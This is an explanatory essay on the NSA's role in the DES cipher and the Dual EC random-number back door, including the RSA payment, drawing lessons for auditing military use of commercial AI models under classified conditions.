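Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. The key changes both messages in a pair identically just before they enter a table, so it cancels out of the comparison. If a table often turns one particular difference into another, the attacker can follow the likely differences through the cipher and work out the key.

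DES resisted this attack much better than it would have with randomly chosen tables. Coppersmith said that IBM's designers had known about the technique by 1974 and had planned for it. Under one of their rules, a given difference between two inputs to a table could produce any particular difference between the outputs at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced the attack to involve many tables. A prediction that had to hold at ten tables would be right at most about once in a million attempts. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

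After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The rules made IBM's own cipher resistant to that technique, but outsiders in the 1970s could not tell whether the secrecy was meant to hide a weakness.

It is less clear how much the NSA contributed to the tables. Coppersmith mentions the agency's technical advice but credits IBM's team with the design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a summary of a classified inquiry, concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and had not tampered with the design. According to an account quoted by SolarSPELL, a digital library, the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. None of these accounts suggests that the NSA weakened the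 tables, but they don't establish whether the tables would have been worse without the agency's help.

### What the short key cost

The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was sufficient. The original proposal was for 64 bits. According to the account quoted by SolarSPELL, the NSA wanted 48, and the two sides compromised on 56.

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another. Each bit removed from the key halves the number of possibilities, so going from 64 bits to 56 made the search 256 times smaller.

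At a workshop in 1976, officials from the standards bureau said that such a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Senate committee said it could not settle the argument, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

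In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours. The EFF had built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000, and it tried more than 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the time needed to try every key depends on the key's length as follows.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
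| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |

The EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. As far as the public record shows, the scientists consulted in 1978 were right about the next ten years. But an intelligence agency could have spent far more than the EFF and built a machine much earlier. The Senate summary does not say whether the NSA had such a machine.

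Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reviewed this history in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He knew of no technical reason for the shorter key, since DES ran no faster with a 56-bit key than it would have with a 64-bit one. He thought the NSA's preference for the shorter key might be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives.

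The short key was at least a weakness that everyone could see. Users who worried about it could make trying every key impractical by encrypting each message three times with two different keys, and some did.

### How a secret number could unlock Dual EC

Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys. Computers collect a little true randomness and use a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the cipher is.

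Dual EC was one of these generators. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain that it uses two published constants, P and Q. Both are points on an elliptic curve, and mathematicians have defined a way to multiply such points by a number. At each step, the generator multiplies a secret number by Q to produce its output, and by P to produce the next secret number.

Ordinary numbers can illustrate the back door. Suppose Q is 7 and P is 21, or three times Q. If the secret number is 5, the output is 35 and the next secret number is 105. An eavesdropper who sees the 35 and knows that P is three times Q can multiply 35 by three to get 105, and then predict every later output without learning that the first secret number was 5.

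If P and Q were ordinary numbers, anyone could find the relation by dividing P by Q. Nobody has published a practical way to do this on the curves that Dual EC uses. But whoever chose the constants could have started with Q and multiplied it by a secret number to get P. The real generator also drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

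### Warnings before and after 2007

The NSA supplied both the Dual EC algorithm and its constants. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that another way of generating Q would have made it much harder for anyone to know the secret relation. He said the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said that he had not understood why this mattered.

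In 2005 Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door to the industry group drafting a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way". NIST responded by adding instructions for users who wanted to make their own constants, but it recommended against doing so and would not certify products that used them.

Researchers then found that Dual EC's output was not properly random. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. Felten partly blames the lack of an elliptic curve specialist on NIST's staff at the time.

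NIST published the standard in June 2006. Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow made the problem public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they reported replacing Q with a constant whose relation to P they knew. In every test, 32 bytes of output were enough to reveal the generator's internal state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, and they did not know whether the designer had kept the secret number.

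That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider audience. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and kept Dual EC in the standard.

Mathematical analysis could show that a back door was possible, but not whether the NSA had intended one. Evidence of intent came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence public standards. The New York Times wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, though nobody outside the agency has publicly produced the secret number.

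Richard George, a retired technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and had told the standards group that "nobody else is gonna use it" because it was so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with reports that the NSA paid a company to make Dual EC the default for its customers.

### The payment to RSA

In the 1990s, RSA, a leading security company, helped defeat an NSA plan for a chip that would have made spying easier. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, its encryption toolkit. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year.

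RSA said it had never entered into a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products", according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). That statement does not deny a payment. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance. If so, RSA may have weakened its product without meaning to.

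That defence is weaker for the years after 2007, when RSA's own experts could read the public warnings. CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, notes that RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only after September 2013. The size of the payment relative to the division's revenue also matters for AI developers, because government work may be a tiny share of a large developer's sales, but the managers of its defence business could depend on it and have a reason to overlook a problem.

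Bernstein and colleagues tested how useful the back door would have been. With other researchers, they put their own constants into several products and attacked encrypted web connections. The attack took a small group of computers less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE and about an hour at most against another.

In September 2013, NIST advised against using Dual EC. The following April, NIST (2014) announced that it had removed the algorithm from the draft of a revised standard, and the final version also left it out. By then more than 50 certified software and hardware modules included Dual EC, though many used a different generator by default.

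### Who could check a secret military use

The NSA accepted strong tables for DES while arguing for a shorter key, so its help with one part of the standard was a poor guide to its conduct on another. Likewise, a government's work with Anthropic on a nuclear classifier is weak evidence of whether its military will respect the company's limits on surveillance.

The full algorithms of both standards were public, so cryptographers could study them without the NSA's permission. Even so, about 13 years passed between the adoption of DES and the published attack that showed how good its tables were. Outsiders found the flaw in Dual EC much faster, but they could not make NIST or RSA act on it until the leak.

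Researchers can study a commercial AI model much as they can study a published encryption algorithm, but they cannot study what an army does with a model on a classified network. OpenAI has published no results from its own checks there, so outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

NIST staff acknowledged in 2014 that they had asked whether they thought Dual EC had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. Before signing a contract, a developer that trusts the Pentagon could similarly ask whether anyone would notice if the department broke the terms.

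Felten suggested that NIST could have removed the need for trust by generating new constants at random in a public ceremony. This would have worked because the constants were not secret. Records of military use contain secrets, so the public cannot inspect them, and someone with a security clearance would have to.

The Senate's 1978 inquiry into DES is a precedent for a congressional investigation of military AI. Senate staff interviewed people from the NSA, IBM and other organisations and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. Their finding that the NSA had not tampered with the design has held up well, but the public had to take it on trust at the time, and the committee could not judge the technical dispute over the key. Staff investigating military AI would need enough technical skill to interpret a model's logs.

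Outside experts could supply that skill. After the Snowden disclosures, NIST opened its records to seven experts from universities, companies and a standards organisation, and each wrote a separate public assessment. A similar panel with security clearances could examine logs from a classified network and publish the number of violations without describing any operation. However, the 2014 experts reviewed only NIST, which wanted to regain public trust, and not the NSA. The Pentagon would have less reason to cooperate, and the government could end a critic's access by withdrawing a clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer.
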